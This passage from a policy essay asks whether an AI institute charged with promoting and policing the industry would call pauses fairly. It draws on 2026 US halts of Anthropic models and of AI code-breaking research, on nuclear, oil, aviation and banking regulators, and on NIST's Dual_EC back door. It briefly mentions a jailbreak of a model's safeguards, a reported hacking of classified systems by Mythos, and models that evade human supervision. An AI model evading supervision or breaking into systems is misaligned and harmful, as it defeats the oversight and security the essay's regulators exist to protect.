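| What had to stop | Foreigners' use of two finished models | AI research on breaking codes |
| Evidence made public | None by the government | That weaknesses exist, but not where |
| Condition for ending | None public at the start | None public |

Both halts began without a public condition for ending them, so neither was a full call for a pause. They still provide some evidence of how neutral the officials were.

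The June order restricted access by nationality, so a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not use Fable 5 but an American criminal could. A jailbreak works for anyone who types it in, so an order based on the danger alone would have covered Americans too. Anthropic came closer to that when it shut the models down for everyone. Officials might reply that they used the legal power they had, and that foreign governments were the attackers they feared most.

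In the autumn the NSA asked AI companies to halt one kind of research, regardless of who at the companies was doing it. Under the rules it has since proposed, nationality would matter again. People in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and one of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research if it were classified.

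The case for secrecy was stronger in the autumn than in June, because announcing which code has a weakness tells attackers where to look. In June the government could have given Anthropic the details privately, since the company already controlled the model and was the only one that could repair it. But Anthropic says it had to work out which report had prompted the order.

Secrecy also caused problems in December, because people began to guess what the flaw was. Soghoian writes that the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised everyone to assume that the two main kinds of web encryption were affected, while a well-known cryptographic programmer tried to infer the flaw from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. If an institute called a pause on AI training without showing its evidence, investors and rival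 companies would presumably guess in the same way.

Anthropic seems to have learned what would end its halt by negotiating with the government. It added guardrails, which fixed the stated problem. In his letter, Lutnick also mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments, which officials wanted anyway. Such added concessions are a risk whenever the body that orders a halt can set the terms for lifting it afterwards.

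The autumn pause may turn into permanent regulation. The NSA's proposals would let the agency see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

### Will officials stop their own companies?

The two halts suggest that American officials will sometimes hold back an American company even when they fear losing the race. In June, officials forced Anthropic to withdraw a product that the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In the autumn, they interrupted research at three leading companies, which one of Reuters' sources said set Anthropic back nearly two months. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several other models without announcing it, and he calls its handling of the encryption scare "smart, proactive thinking".

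The June case is more relevant to an institute with a dual mandate. The NSA mainly handles intelligence and security, but the Commerce Department acted even though it has to promote American industry. The department may have had stronger reasons than it gave. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's chief had told him Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all US classified systems within hours. No government agency has publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

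Both dangers were also the kind security officials already worry about, so neither episode tests how they would handle a model that evades human control.

Neither halt stopped the industry from training models. The June order restricted who could use two finished systems, and the autumn request covered a single field of research. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July, after a preview that the government had required. A two-month halt to all frontier training could use up two-thirds of the US lead over China, which is only 90 days by some estimates, whereas two months without code-breaking research would leave most of that lead intact. The government's willingness to seek the narrower halts is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a halt to all frontier training.

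The NSA may not have sacrificed anything by asking for the autumn pause. A code-breaking agency gains from learning of a new weakness before anyone else, and a halt followed by a right of first look would give it that advantage. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information could answer. The request is therefore weaker evidence of how seriously the NSA took the danger than a similar request from a body with nothing to gain.

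### Was Anthropic singled out?

Many people had reason to see the June order as punishment. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators through "fear-mongering", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* mentions analysts who linked the order to these political disagreements as well as to security.

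One of Anthropic's arguments suggests that the government was biased, though the company did not accuse it of bias. Anthropic said that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. The order covered only Anthropic's models, although GPT-5.5 could supposedly find the same flaws without any jailbreak.

This comparison is weak evidence of the administration's motive. The flaws in the demonstration were minor, but the model behind Fable's safeguards was much better at hacking than most models, and officials may have feared that a wider jailbreak would give users access to that ability. Anthropic itself expected that somebody would eventually find one. The administration would therefore probably have targeted Anthropic's model first whether it was frightened or vindictive.

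The timing doesn't fit the revenge explanation well either. About a week before the order, Gizmodo relayed a Reuters report that the dispute between Anthropic and the administration was "showing signs of easing". Officials then lifted the order within 18 days. Defence Industry Europe cites unofficial sources who say the government first asked Anthropic to fix the problem and disable the model temporarily, and that the company refused. If that is true, the order looks more like an escalation after a refusal than revenge. Anthropic's statement does not mention such a request.

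The evidence therefore supports a charge of bias between countries better than one of bias between firms. The order explicitly discriminated against foreigners, whatever the officials who wrote it felt about Anthropic. On the treatment of firms, the secrecy VandeHei describes is the larger problem. If the government has blocked several models without naming them, a smaller competitor can't find out whether they belong to all the major companies in fair proportion or mostly to one that has annoyed the White House.

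Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair and clear process based on technical facts. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues for much the same process, but doubts that governments should intervene in releases at all. OpenAI's Sam Altman was more accommodating about cryptography, saying the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and "who sees what when".

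### Goldwasser's case against slowing down

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposed any attempt to slow the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that codes earn trust by surviving attacks from capable people, and that no one can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. She does support keeping quiet for a time about discoveries that threaten systems in use, so that engineers can repair them. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is common among cryptographers.

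Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, agreeing that slower research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies had reportedly just paused at the NSA's request, so the statement suggests that they complied without being persuaded. Soghoian likewise told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not.

The NSA's best reply is that spies could steal an attack developed by an American laboratory, since a finished attack is easy to copy. If Chinese researchers would find the same weaknesses themselves within a few months, the pause mostly wastes time that defenders need. But it might protect everyone for years if those researchers could learn of the weaknesses only by stealing.

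Her argument applies only partly to a pause in training AI. The weaknesses in today's codes, as the companies said, "have always existed", and researchers who find one give defenders a chance to replace the code. A company that trains a dangerous model creates a new danger, and doing so first makes nobody safer unless the model also helps with defence. But her point about national borders applies in both cases, and is the familiar objection to a pause in only one country.

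### Reactions abroad

The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) had no warning that the June order would end their access, according to IBTimes UK. The alliance shared the concern about frontier AI and issued its own warning that month, Defense One (2026) reported. Defense One also relayed an official's account that the NSA's own red teams, who attack systems to find their weak points, had lost access to Mythos.

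Governments that lose access to an AI tool overnight have a reason to want one that Washington can't switch off. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that other countries now have a strong incentive to develop their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. If they did, a later general pause would be harder to arrange, because more developers would have to agree to it, and some would exist because their governments no longer trusted American decisions about access.

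It is less clear what Chinese developers made of either halt. The June order was unlikely to persuade them to stop anything, since it treated them as part of the threat. The autumn pause might have been more convincing because US officials did not mean them to hear about it. Officials trying to frighten Chinese laboratories into stopping would have announced the pause, not kept it quiet for weeks. But a laboratory that believed the leaks could conclude that AI code-breaking had become worth pursuing, and start work on it while the Americans waited.

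## Regulators told to promote the industry they policed

Two halts in one year are too few to show how a dual mandate affects an agency over decades. Regulators of nuclear power, offshore oil, aviation and banking have much longer records. Their governments told them, or the ministries above them, to promote an industry as well as police it, and most later lost the duty to promote it. Their decisions before and after that change are evidence of whether an official duty to promote an industry biases close judgements in its favour.

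### Rewarding what is easy to measure

One of two goals can suffer even if everyone is honest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

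The two economists' model shows when the opponents are right. A worker decides how much effort, t, to put into each of several tasks, at a personal cost C(t). The employer can't see the effort and pays according to a noisy measure of it. With a single measure, the job is worth this much to the worker:

α·μ(t) + β − C(t) − ½·r·α²·σ²

Here β is a fixed wage, α is the reward per unit of measured performance, and μ(t) is the average measured performance that the effort produces. The last term is the cost of an uncertain income, where σ² is the noise in the measure and r is how much the worker dislikes risk. In much of the article C depends only on total effort, so the worker loses nothing by moving an hour from one task to another, and she will move it to whichever task raises her measured performance more. When α is above zero, she gives no effort to a task that doesn't affect the measure.

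Suppose an official on a fixed salary willingly works 40 hours a week, 20 comparing domestic and foreign AI models and 20 looking for dangers, and that both kinds of work are necessary, so the value of her week is the product of the hours, 20 × 20 = 400. Her superiors then start to reward comparisons because they can count them. She now works 45 hours, all on comparisons, and her week is worth 45 × 0 = 0. Her superiors would have done better to keep paying only the fixed salary, which Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude can be best even when an employer has good measures of output. Their other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, which is the economic case for splitting an agency.

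Civil servants don't work on commission, but their superiors can still reward and punish them. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, notes that Congress can cut an agency's budget or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing, and that the president can remove political appointees. He predicts that agencies will do badly at goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with easily measured ones. This can happen even if no company has captured the agency and its staff want exactly what Congress wants.

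Biber's prediction depends on whether doing one task makes the other harder, and for an AI institute it often doesn't. The same hacking test can serve both goals, so a mandate to promote competitiveness needn't make the testing worse. The goals conflict when the institute has to decide whether to stop domestic companies. An institute with both mandates could therefore be good at testing but bad at calling pauses, so CAISI's sound measurements are not evidence that it would call pauses well.

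Ranking the goals in law only partly resolves conflicts between them. Biber notes that Congress has put conservation ahead of recreation in the national parks, but park managers still have to decide how much development for tourists is too much.

Officials also care about their reputations, which matter for their next job. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) finds that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, and that the problem is worse when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency is pursuing. An official gains little by doing a job well if nobody knows it was her job. CAISSI's competitiveness charge is fuzzy in this sense, because it isn't stated in any single task. The paper also concludes that agencies with several missions get less autonomy. This would fit the White House's growing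 control over CAISSI, though ordinary politics could explain that just as well.

### Nuclear power in America and Japan

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and ensure its safety. Critics complained through the 1960s and early 1970s that its safety programmes were too weak to prevent a disaster, according to *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan's 2012 dissertation on regulators with several jobs.

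In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach the core of a model reactor, which raised the possibility that a real core could melt after a pipe break. The commission could have stopped licensing new plants until it understood the problem. Instead, it issued interim rules, kept licensing, and later held long public hearings at which some of its own experts criticised the rules.

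Congress split the commission in 1974, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the development of nuclear power to a separate agency. In March 1979, two weeks before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the new regulator ordered five reactors in the eastern United States to shut down because engineers had found an error in the calculations of how well the reactors' pipes would withstand an earthquake. No earthquake had struck and no pipe had broken, and an oil shortage made the lost electricity expensive to replace.

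That order is the best example here of a regulator stopping a domestic industry before anybody was hurt. The split may not explain it, though, because the two decisions differed in more than the regulator's duties. The 1979 error was in arithmetic, and nobody could seriously dispute it. In 1971, engineers were arguing about whether tests on a small model showed anything about a full-sized reactor. A regulator with no duty to promote the industry might also have hesitated then, and one with that duty might have felt forced to act in 1979. Warning signs in an AI model are likely to resemble the Idaho tests more than the pipe calculations.

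Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2009 a geologist warned a government panel that a ninth-century tsunami had been larger than the Fukushima Daiichi plant could withstand. The agency let the plant's operator, Tepco, keep it running while Tepco studied the matter. The tsunami of March 2011 flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

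The first important shutdown after the disaster came at a politician's request. In May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to close its Hamaoka plant, which stands in an area where seismologists expected a major earthquake. He had no legal power to order this, but the company agreed within days. His request resembled a pause call by an institute that can't compel anyone, and it succeeded because the public had just watched another plant fail. A company that stops voluntarily on a stated condition also risks having that condition changed. Kan said Hamaoka could reopen once Chubu had built a seawall and taken other safety measures. Chubu built the wall, but a new regulator had meanwhile introduced stricter rules, and the plant was still shut a decade later.

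Carrigan reports that by August 2011 the government had announced that it would remove the trade ministry from nuclear oversight and place a new safety agency under the environment ministry. The new agency, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened in September 2012 and has been willing to rule against plant operators. In 2020 a reactor at Sendai, in southern Japan, had to shut because its operator had missed the authority's deadline for building a counter-terrorism facility. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath.

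The old agency would probably not have made those decisions. But Japanese voters, judges and local governors all became warier of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, so some of the change would have happened even if the regulator had stayed where it was.

### An oil regulator and a blocked moratorium

The US Minerals Management Service, created in 1982, collected the government's oil and gas revenue, leased offshore areas to oil companies and regulated those companies' safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. Within a month of the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the service into three because of its "three distinct and conflicting missions".

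Plenty of evidence suggested that the regulator was lenient. Government investigators had found that staff in one district office accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from the companies they inspected. One scientist told a reporter that staff were "not allowed to conclude that the drilling will have an impact". The service had begun discussing safety-management standards with the industry in 1991, but the standards became compulsory only after the spill.

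Carrigan accepts much of this evidence but disputes many critics' explanation that the service neglected safety because it collected money from production. He found that the tax collectors and the safety regulators hardly dealt with each other. They worked in different places, with different skills and poorly connected computer systems. The service's designers had deliberately separated them because its predecessor had neglected tax collection. For most of the service's history, its troubles came from too little contact between the two groups.

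Leasing and safety regulation did sit in the same division, so a conflict there was more plausible. But Carrigan argues that from the mid-1990s presidents, Congress and the public all wanted more offshore oil, and that the service gave them what they wanted. A separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure. He notes that offshore spills had been at historic lows until the service's last year, but he doesn't claim that it did its job well. Such a record, he says, can hide the risk of a rare but enormous accident. Likewise, several years without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence that one is unlikely.

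In late May 2010 the Interior Department did call a pause, suspending deepwater drilling for six months and stopping work on 33 wells. President Barack Obama had proposed opening more of the coast to drilling only three weeks before the explosion, and the department earned money from production. So officials with a strong reason to keep drilling going did suspend it, but only after eleven workers had died and while oil was still pouring into the sea.

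Companies that served the rigs sued, and in June a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the moratorium. He found that the department had not explained why the failure of one rig justified stopping all the others. The department had also weakened its case with a safety report that wrongly implied outside engineers had reviewed and supported the halt. Several of those engineers objected publicly. In July the department issued a new moratorium with fuller reasons, then lifted it in October, ahead of schedule.

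An AI institute would find the judge's objection just as hard to answer. If one company's model evaded its supervisors, the other companies would ask why they had to stop too. An institute that called a general pause would need evidence about models it might not have tested. A bad explanation also does more damage when the institute giving it has a known conflict of interest, because people are quicker to see a mistake as deception.

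### How the FAA lost a duty and kept a habit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the best test of what happens when legislators remove a regulator's duty to promote its industry. The FAA kept its name and much of its work, so the effect of removing that duty is easier to isolate than it would be at an agency that Congress broke up.

A 1958 law told the FAA to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted its development and safety, and to encourage civil aviation. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, and critics said that the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety. The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to reconsider the dual mandate. In October Congress removed the language about "promoting" aviation and added more about safety, according to Lunken, in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*

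In 1996 Congress made promoting aviation a lower priority for the FAA but did not remove the duty entirely. Biber quotes the law as it stood in 2000, which still required the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". Vote Smart's summary for voters, *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996*, overstates the change when it describes the agency as responsible "only for promoting aviation safety".

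The 737 MAX tested the reformed agency. Boeing's new airliner had software that could push the nose down when a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, and the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions. That December FAA engineers estimated that, without a fix, the worldwide fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

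FAA officials had an estimate of the danger and judged it tolerable for a few months, so they were deciding how much danger would justify a pause. An average of one crash every few years can seem bearable if a repair is on the way. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash. The two crashes killed 346 people.

China grounded the plane on 11 March, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had found no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the plane the next day, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents. President Trump announced the decision himself, a day after Boeing's chief executive had called him to defend the plane.

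The FAA's supporters could say that it waited for evidence, as a technical agency should, and that the wait lasted only three days. China's regulator acted faster but may not have been neutral, because China was developing a competing airliner and was in a trade dispute with the United States. But the grounding was expensive for Chinese airlines, which flew more of these planes than any other country's airlines did.

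The months between the crashes look worse for the FAA than the last three days. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", along with Boeing's engineering and secrecy. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and its Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The same article reports the finding that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. That secrecy would have hampered any regulator, whatever its mandate.

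The FAA had also authorised Boeing employees to carry out much of the safety certification on its behalf, because it lacked the staff to check every part of a modern airliner. Congress left that arrangement in place when it deleted the word "promoting". The FAA also continued to oversee one dominant American manufacturer, which accounted for a large share of the country's exports and competed closely with Europe's Airbus. Even without a legal duty to promote the industry, officials could see that a grounding would hurt it.

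Four groundings allow a rough comparison of the agency with and without its full promotional charge.

| Aircraft | Full promotional charge? | What happened | FAA grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | Yes | Crash in Chicago, 25 May 1979 | 6 June 1979 |
| Boeing 787 | No | Battery failures, 7 and 16 January 2013 | 16 January 2013 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No | Crashes, 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 | 13 March 2019 |
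| Boeing 737 MAX 9 | No | Panel blew out in flight, 5 January 2024 | 6 January 2024 |

The FAA still had its full legal duty to promote aviation when it grounded the DC-10, another American airliner, after a single crash. It deserves only part of the credit, because a federal judge had ordered it to act the day before. But it kept the plane grounded for several weeks after European airlines had resumed flying theirs. Forty years later, after part of that duty had been removed, the FAA was among the last regulators to ground the MAX. These cases are too few and too different to show that the removal had no effect, but they suggest that the evidence, and who was pressing the agency at the time, mattered more than the wording of its law.

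In 2024 the FAA grounded the MAX 9 one day after an accident in which nobody died. It then barred Boeing from increasing MAX production until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control. This was close to calling a pause, and it applied to the country's most important aircraft maker. Congress had tightened certification rules in 2020, which may have helped. The more obvious difference is that the FAA had been badly embarrassed and needed to rebuild its reputation.

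### What foreign regulators stopped believing

For decades, regulators abroad had largely relied on the FAA to judge whether American airliners were safe, and the FAA had relied on them for foreign planes. After the MAX crashes, foreign regulators ran their own reviews. The FAA cleared the repaired plane in November 2020. European and Canadian regulators followed in January 2021, after European pilots had flown it, and they allowed crews to silence a distracting false alarm in a way the FAA did not. China's regulator approved the repairs only in December 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023.

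Foreign regulators believed the FAA when it grounded the plane, but doubted its assurances before the grounding that the plane could fly and afterwards that it could fly again. The threshold model predicts this pattern for an institute that is biased towards its home industry. Congress had removed most of the promotional language 22 years before the grounding, but the change did little to preserve trust in the FAA when people had another reason to doubt it.

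The system still worked despite the loss of trust, because a European regulator could examine the plane's design, put its own pilots in the cockpit and keep the plane out of European airspace until it was satisfied. The reviews delayed Boeing but gave passengers a reason to board that did not depend on the FAA. Foreign governments have no such access to an unreleased American AI model.

### Britain's vanishing and returning duty

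Financial promoters and regulators worry about foreign rivals much as AI officials do, because banks can move business from London to New York or Frankfurt. A law passed in 2000 required Britain's Financial Services Authority to take account of the country's competitive position when it regulated. This was a consideration rather than a formal objective, but it suited politicians of both main parties, who wanted a "light touch" for the City of London.

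In September 2007 customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The authority had not restrained the bank's risky borrowing. The authority's own auditors later blamed thin staffing and poor supervision. After the 2008 banking crisis, the Treasury put more of the blame on excessive concern for competitiveness. Parliament dropped the duty in a 2012 law that replaced the authority with two new regulators.

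American regulators without the British duty also missed the crisis. In *Structured to Fail?*, the 2017 book that grew out of the dissertation, Carrigan mentions a bankruptcy examiner's report on the investment bank Lehman Brothers. A congressman who cited the report said that neither the New York Federal Reserve nor the securities regulator had stopped Lehman from using accounting tricks to hide its debts. The belief that markets would police themselves was common in both Britain and the United States, so the wording of one British law can't explain it.

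In 2023 Parliament brought competitiveness back by giving both regulators a secondary objective of supporting the economy's growth and international competitiveness. The new duty is formally stronger than the old one because it is an objective, but the regulators may pursue it only as far as their main objectives, which include safety and consumer protection, allow. CAISSI's task list contains no such ranking.

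The ranking should help in an obvious conflict, such as when a bank is about to fail. It will help less with the many small decisions in which officials can tell themselves that a looser rule does not reduce safety. Competitiveness is also easier to measure than safety, because a regulator can track how quickly it approves new firms but cannot count the crises it has prevented. If Biber's theory is right, approvals will gradually get faster. It is too soon to know, since bad lending often looks profitable for years.

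American nuclear regulation has moved the same way. In 2024, fifty years after the split, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Carrigan describes a cycle in which governments create regulators with several missions, break them up after a disaster and later create them again. An AI institute that lost its competitiveness charge after an accident would probably get it back once people had forgotten the accident.

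### Carrigan's evidence on 144 agencies

The famous disasters are a biased sample, because people rarely investigate an agency's structure when nothing goes wrong. Carrigan therefore compared 144 US federal agencies. Between 2002 and 2008, George W. Bush's White House budget office and the agencies rated more than a thousand programmes from 0 to 100 on whether they achieved their goals. Carrigan combined these scores for each agency and added staff surveys from 2006 and 2008.

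| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agree they know how their work relates to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Only regulation | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Regulation and other goals | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The 38 agencies with mixed goals scored about nine points lower than the other 106. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for the agencies' funding and political leaning. Most other combinations of government work, such as research with grant-giving, showed no clear penalty. On average, then, Carrigan's data support the critics' view that dual mandates hurt performance.

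His data fit the critics' explanation less well. If mixed agencies sacrificed safety to promotion, they should do badly at regulating and well at everything else, but they did about equally badly at both, scoring 49.0 on regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest. Staff at mixed agencies were also less sure how their work fitted in. This confusion about goals accounted for part of the gap between mixed agencies and others, but a substantial difference remained after Carrigan allowed for it.

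Carrigan suggests that the rest comes from a coordination problem. Two goals may conflict even though the work behind them overlaps. Before 1982, one US agency leased offshore land and another supervised drilling, and between them they duplicated some work and overlooked other work. Putting both jobs in one agency can solve that problem but creates a conflict of goals. If managers then separate the two groups to reduce the conflict, the groups stop sharing what they know. He argues that a mixed agency can therefore perform worse than a single-purpose one and still be better than two separate agencies that need each other's information.

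The Federal Reserve's defenders make a similar case for letting it supervise banks as well as set interest rates. Its former chairs Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker told Congress that close contact with banks improved its other decisions. An AI institute could argue likewise that staff who work with companies on security learn things about their models that an inspector without that contact would miss.

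The scores came from officials in a Republican White House, who gave higher marks to more conservative agencies, and Carrigan could correct for this only roughly. The scores also depended on whether an agency met its official goals, and a regulator can meet all of them in the year before a catastrophe. Not all 38 mixed agencies promoted the industry they regulated. A regulator that also runs a research programme counts as mixed, though the two jobs may conflict very little.

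That last weakness matters most for CAISSI, and Carrigan's later work partly addresses it. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse largely because they have to support and restrain the same people at once. An institute that acts as the AI industry's main contact in government and might also have to stop it would be in that position. According to the same article, the usual remedies, ranking the goals or separating the staff, can lead to neglect of one goal or poor coordination.

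Carrigan's findings only partly support the claim about biased judgements. A regulator that must also help its industry is likely to regulate worse, but the data do not show that it consistently sides with the industry. Political pressure can push it either way, as Japan and the MAX 9 suggest. This makes an AI institute's bias harder to predict, and so harder to correct for.

### Where AI differs

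Unlike CAISSI, all these regulators could order a company to stop or sat below a minister who could. The FAA also had a routine for grounding aircraft and returning them to service, in which engineers identify a fault, the manufacturer repairs it and the regulator checks the repair. Nobody can be as confident of repairing a model that evades supervision, so an AI pause would be harder to end and officials would have more reason to avoid starting one.

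Most of the halts came after an accident. The damage from a plane crash is limited, and investigators can usually find the cause. Regulators learned from ValuJet, Deepwater Horizon and the MAX after people who had no say in the matter had died. If the first serious AI accident were much larger, a regulator that acted promptly after it would still be too late. The 1979 shutdown of five reactors is the more useful precedent, and it depended on an error that anyone competent could check.

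Foreign rivalry is stronger in AI as well. When the American regulator shut five reactors, no other country gained a military advantage. Airbus gained from the MAX grounding, but other countries had already stopped flying the plane, so Boeing's lost sales didn't depend on the FAA alone. An American institute that called a domestic-only pause would give up part of a lead that its government calls vital to national security. None of the older regulators had to weigh such a loss, so an AI institute would probably be less willing than they were to stop a domestic industry.

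## How US cryptographic standards won and lost trust abroad

A foreign AI developer can't inspect an unreleased American model the way European regulators inspected the 737 MAX, so it would have to decide whether to take the institute's word. NIST, which houses the institute, and its predecessor have asked foreigners to trust them on cryptography since the 1970s. Cryptography, the mathematics of codes, protects bank payments, private messages and most web traffic.

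NIST writes its cryptographic standards for US government computers, but companies and governments worldwide use them too. According to NIST, a 2002 law requires it to consult other agencies, including the NSA. The NSA protects American secrets and also reads other countries', so it can gain from a weakness that nobody else knows about. NIST's record is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether foreign developers would accept the institute's technical judgement.

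### Suspicion before the competition

NIST's predecessor adopted its first public cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in the 1970s. IBM had designed it, but the NSA pressed for a key of only 56 bits, and the final version had new internal tables that nobody explained. Outsiders suspected sabotage. Two American experts, Steven Lipner of Microsoft and Edward Felten of Princeton, recounted this history for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. Cryptographers later found that the new tables protected DES against an attack that was not publicly known at the time. The short key did weaken the cipher. Felten knew of no technical reason for it, though Lipner says it suited the chips of the time.

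The NSA had apparently strengthened one part of DES and weakened another, and outsiders needed years to tell the two changes apart. In the early 1990s the government deepened the distrust by promoting a telephone scrambler that used a secret cipher, with two federal agencies, one of them NIST, holding the keys needed to decrypt calls.

### How a Belgian cipher became the American standard

On 2 January 1997 NIST announced that it would develop an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and it asked for designs that September. The cipher had to be public and free for anyone in the world to use, according to *Status Report on the First Round*. The NSA did not enter a design, and in August 1998 NIST accepted 15 candidates. The cryptographer Thomas Berson lists designers from 15 countries, including Armenia, Costa Rica, Israel, Japan and Norway.

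The contest gave many of the world's best code-breakers a reason to attack one another's work. They broke Deutsche Telekom's entry at the conference where the company presented it. In 1999 NIST cut the field to five and invited another round of attacks.

Three of the five AES finalists were American. Miles Smid, who led the work at NIST, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that some Europeans reportedly expected IBM to win because it had worked with NIST on DES. On 2 October 2000, NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST's *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* explains the choice, drawing on what outsiders found during the public rounds. Route Fifty's *Experts approve of new encryption standard* (2000) mentions observers who thought a Belgian cipher might calm fears of an American back door.

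NIST published the AES standard in November 2001 and says it had validated more than 5,700 implementations by 2020. That number is partly due to companies needing validation to sell to the US government. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel gave better evidence of trust abroad when he told the Visiting Committee that AES had become a de facto worldwide standard and that some users protect classified data with it. A government that knew of a flaw in AES would take a large risk by using it to protect its own secrets.

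### Two constants and a secret number

Encryption needs random numbers so that attackers can't guess the keys. Computers produce these numbers with a generator, which turns a little true randomness into a long series of numbers. The generator keeps a secret internal state, and at each step it produces an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output.

In 2006 NIST standardised a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had supplied. It uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a rule for adding such points together. Adding P to itself *s* times gives *s*P, which a computer can do quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *s*P to *s* when the numbers are large. If *s* is the current state and x( ) means a point's horizontal coordinate, then

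output = x(*s*Q)

next state = x(*s*P)

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain the trick. Some number *d* always exists for which P = *d*Q. Nobody can feasibly compute it from P and Q, but whoever made the constants could have chosen *d* first and kept it. That person sees one output, works out the point *s*Q from it and multiplies by *d*:

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The horizontal coordinate of *s*P is the next state, so the rest of the series is now predictable.

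The same method works in a small example that uses powers in place of multiples of points and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Let Q = 5 and *d* = 3, so P is 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. If the state is 7, the output is the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17, and the next state is the remainder of 10⁷, which is 14. An eavesdropper who sees 17 and knows the secret 3 can compute 17³ = 4,913, which also leaves 14, the next state.

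The real generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try at most 65,536 possibilities. Nobody outside the NSA is known to have *d*. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers therefore put their own constants into commercial software and attacked web connections that used it. A small cluster of computers recovered the state in under three seconds when attacking one version of a library from the company RSA Security. Attacks on other software took an hour or more.

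### Warnings that NIST explained away

NIST had many chances to stop this. In October 2004 its cryptographer John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the American standards committee, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". He added that the NSA had blocked a different way of generating it and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly.

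In 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the generator's output was measurably biased. Discarding more of each output would have reduced the bias and closed the back door, but NIST published the standard unchanged. The standard let users make their own constants, but a product had to use the NSA's to get official certification.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had by then accepted the generator too. Of 24 voting countries, 19 approved its draft standard for random numbers in 2003. The United States objected to the whole draft and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG. ISO adopted the replacement in 2005.

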